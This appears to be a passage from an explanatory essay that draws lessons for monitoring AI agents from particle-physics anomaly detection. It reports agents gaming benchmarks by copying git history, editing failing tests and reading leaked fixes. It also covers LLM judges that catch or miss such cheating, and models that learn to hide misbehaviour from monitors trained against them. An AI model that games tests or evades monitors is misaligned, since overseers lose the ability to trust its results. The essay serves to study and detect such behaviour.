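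Some physicists think blinding does more harm than good. Golub (2023) argues in *Blind analysis in Physics experiments* that there is little evidence of bias in physics, and that blinding makes it harder to find errors or follow up surprises. KTeV had to remove its sign flip early to study its errors properly. Chekanov (2021) adds in *A note on blind technique for new physics searches in particle physics* that traditional blinding cannot work for many searches in which the data are more precise than physicists' understanding of the background. The two-step approach avoids much of this conflict because physicists can explore freely during screening and apply the strict rules only during confirmation.

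Agent logs may also be hard to blind. Golub quotes two supporters of blinding, Klein and Roodman, who concede that perhaps no blind technique works when people identify signals by inspecting events one by one, as reviewers do when they read agent runs. Reviewers could still borrow a practice from clinical trials, where the doctors do not know which patients received the drug. If someone removes the model names and dates and mixes the two groups of runs, a reviewer can't judge an ambiguous step more harshly because it came from the model under suspicion. However, writing style might still reveal which model produced a run.

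### Ruling out a faulty instrument

A dead patch in a detector can make energy seem to vanish, just as an invisible particle would. CMS therefore checks its detector continuously, and people certify each period of data as good or bad before physicists analyze it.

The CMS electromagnetic calorimeter measures the energy of electrons and photons with 75,848 crystals. Its older monitoring system compares readings with fixed thresholds, but aging electronics and changing conditions produce faults that nobody has written a threshold for. The CMS ECAL Collaboration (2023), in *Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection System for Online Data Quality Monitoring*, describes an autoencoder that looks for these. The team used 100,000 images from data that people had certified as good. Each image shows how often each group of 25 crystals registered a signal over about 23 seconds. The system works in four steps:

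1. It adjusts the image for the number of collisions taking place at the time.
2. The autoencoder compresses and restores the image, which gives an error for each group of crystals.
3. The system divides each error by that group's usual activity, because some parts of the calorimeter receive many more particles than others.
4. It multiplies the errors from three consecutive images.

The last step works because chance fluctuations usually don't persist the way real faults do. If a healthy group has errors of 10, 1 and 1 in three consecutive images, the product is 10. A broken group with an error of 10 in all three scores 1,000.

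The team tested the system by adding artificial faults to good images and setting the threshold to catch 99 percent of them. For a single dead group in the central part of the calorimeter, the last two steps cut the false discovery rate from 51 percent to 4.1 percent. A method similar to the older thresholds had a false discovery rate of 80 percent, even after multiplying consecutive images. Many of the remaining false alarms were probably real faults that the people certifying the data had missed.

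CMS began using the autoencoder during data taking in 2022. It flagged a group of crystals that went dead intermittently, an early sign of failure that the older system could easily miss. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection System for Data Quality Monitoring in the CMS ECAL* reports that the autoencoder continued to detect problems the existing monitoring had missed. Autoencoders have found unexpected faults in the detector, but not yet a new particle.

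The autoencoder also learned to treat some long-standing faults as normal because the training images contained them. CMS keeps a separate map of known faults. An agent monitor could have the same problem if a tool was already broken when the team collected the monitor's training runs.

Agents have no crystals, but the systems around them can fail in ways that look like a change in behavior:

| Fault | What reviewers might see | A possible check |
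|---|---|---|
| Broken tool | Strange workarounds after a search wrongly finds nothing | Search for something known to be there |
| Changed environment | An agent suddenly opening files it never used before | Compare files and permissions before and after the change |
| Logging error | Twice as many payments, because the log records each one twice | Compare the log with the payment service's own records |

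A team could also run a fixed script every day in place of the agent. The script always makes the same tool calls, so any change in its log must come from the tools, the environment or the logging. This idea is an analogy with detector monitoring, but some checks of this kind already exist. Zhong and colleagues describe Inspect Scout, a tool from the AI Security Institute that scans agent transcripts for known problems, including badly configured environments.

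Finding a fault does not always clear the agent. The outdated SWE-bench setup exposed future bug fixes by mistake, but the model still chose to look at them. Multiplying consecutive readings would also be a poor way to look for misbehavior itself, because misbehavior can be a single act, such as deleting a database.

### What drives the score?

If an excess survives these checks, physicists need to know what the unusual events have in common. CMS practiced working this out on the top quarks that its classifier had found without labels. The team took the 1 percent of jets with the highest anomaly scores, replaced one feature, such as the jet's mass, with values from other jets chosen at random, and measured how much the scores changed. It averaged the change over 100 repetitions, then did the same for each of the other features. A large change means the classifier relied heavily on that feature.

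The three most important features were the jet's mass, its score for containing a bottom quark, and a measure of whether it had three cores. The team then compared the high-scoring jets with all the jets in the same region to see how these features differed. Vami says physicists would need this reasoning to characterize a real discovery.

Both checks can mislead. The number of particles in a jet affected the score, but its distribution looked much the same in both groups. *Machine-learning techniques for model-independent searches in dijet final states* suggests that the classifier may have used this number only in combination with another feature. The paper also warns that a classifier trained to find the signal will pick out the background events that most resemble it. The high-scoring events therefore give a good idea of what the signal is like, but not an accurate measurement of it.

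Shuffling can also understate a feature's importance if another feature carries the same information. For example, if a classifier receives both the number of steps in an agent's run and the run's length in minutes, shuffling one may have little effect because the other still shows that the run was long. The "active subspaces" method in *Model-Agnostic Signal Discovery with Machine Learning* partly avoids this by looking for the combinations of features that the score is most sensitive to.

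For agents, checking which features drive a classifier's score could help reviewers decide where to look first. If the classifier separates this week's runs from last week's mainly by the number of failed tool calls, a broken tool is a better first guess than a deceptive model. But the check explains only the high score, and someone still has to read the runs to find out why the agent acted as it did.

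### From a cluster to a rule

By analogy with the physicists' two steps, a team that finds a strange cluster of agent actions could proceed as follows:

1. Read examples from the cluster, along with the steps before and after them.
2. Write down a hypothesis, such as "the new model edits failing tests more often than the old one", and define exactly what counts as an edit.
3. Decide how many new runs to collect and what result would count against the hypothesis.
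4. Test it on those runs.
5. If it holds, write a rule or an evaluation for the behavior.

Suppose the old model edits a failing test in 1 percent of runs and the new one in 3 percent. In 2,500 independent runs of each, the team would expect 25 edits from the old model and 75 from the new one. The difference of 50 typically varies by about 10, the square root of the 100 total edits, so it is five sigma. Establishing the same difference within a search of 200,000 comparisons would take about seven sigma, or 4,900 runs of each model.

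Zhong and colleagues describe Docent, software that turns a question about agents' behavior into precise criteria, searches transcripts for matches and counts them. A person still has to think of the question, and a tool like Hodoscope can help with that.

Agent developers can also test a suspected cause by removing it, whereas physicists cannot switch off a particle and repeat the collisions. When OpenHands removed the git history from Commit0, MiniMax-M2.5's score dropped sharply, which was much stronger evidence of copying than the cluster alone. Removing the history also closed the loophole, so no monitor was needed for it.

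When developers can't remove the cause, they can turn the finding into a supervised monitor or a new test, as OpenAI did after its long-running model misbehaved. Zhong and colleagues tried a supervised monitor on ImpossibleBench. They spent less than ten minutes choosing six examples of cheating from clusters that Hodoscope had found. They then added the examples to the instructions for language-model judges, with notes on why each was wrong. The original instructions already told the judges to look for cheating and said that changing the tests was unacceptable.

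The table shows results averaged over runs from three agent models. The last two columns give the share of cheating runs each judge caught at a threshold that falsely flagged 5 percent of honest runs.

| Judge | AUC before | AUC after | Caught before | Caught after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.619 | 0.684 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.679 | 0.712 | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.905 | 0.907 | 70.6% | 65.0% |
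| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.967 | 0.926 | 86.0% | 58.0% |

The examples helped the two weaker judges somewhat, though GPT-4o-mini still caught nothing at that threshold. But they reduced GPT-5.4-mini's detection by 28 percentage points. Zhong and colleagues suggest that stronger judges already recognized these tricks, and that the examples may have narrowed their attention to those patterns at the expense of their own reasoning.

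This was one benchmark and one set of examples, so another set might work better. But it shows that a team should retest a judge after adding a discovery to its instructions, including on kinds of misbehavior that the new examples don't cover. It may be safer to leave a strong judge's instructions alone and run a separate check for the new behavior, though the team would then have to count the false alarms from both.

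### Unusual behavior may not be wrong

Physicists who confirm an unexpected particle have made a discovery, but a team that confirms an unexpected habit in an AI agent still has to decide whether it matters. The answer can depend on the task. Reading a project's git history is good practice when fixing a bug at work, but on the Commit0 benchmark it was cheating, because it meant copying the answers.

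Zhong and colleagues deliberately leave it to people to judge whether flagged behavior is misbehavior, because the answer depends on where the agent is working and a significance test can't determine it.

Reviewers may also disagree about a case. The instructions for the agent that sent the false murder tip did not prohibit submitting forms, so one reviewer might blame the agent and another the instructions. A team can have two people judge each case separately and see how often they agree. If they often disagree, the team probably needs a clearer rule for the agent before it can write one for the monitor. Hiding the model's name would also help, since a company's staff may excuse their own model.

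### What happens if developers train on the flags

Once a monitor can recognize some misbehavior, developers may be tempted to penalize the agent during training whenever the monitor flags it. Unlike protons, which do not change in response to what a trigger selects, a model can learn from the monitor. Research cited by Zhong and colleagues suggests that this kind of training can teach a model to hide the signs of misbehavior while continuing to misbehave, which would make the monitor less informative.

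A drop in flags after such training is therefore hard to interpret. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 100 of 10,000 runs and the monitor catches 80 of them. After training, the monitor flags only eight runs. The agent may be misbehaving in ten runs, with the monitor still catching 80 percent, or it may still be misbehaving in 100, with the monitor catching 8 percent.

The flags alone can't distinguish these cases, but reviewers could read 1,000 runs chosen at random. They would expect to find about one bad run in the first case and about ten in the second. They need evidence that the model can't easily disguise, such as records of which files it changed, because a model that has learned to fool the monitor may also fool people who read its explanations.
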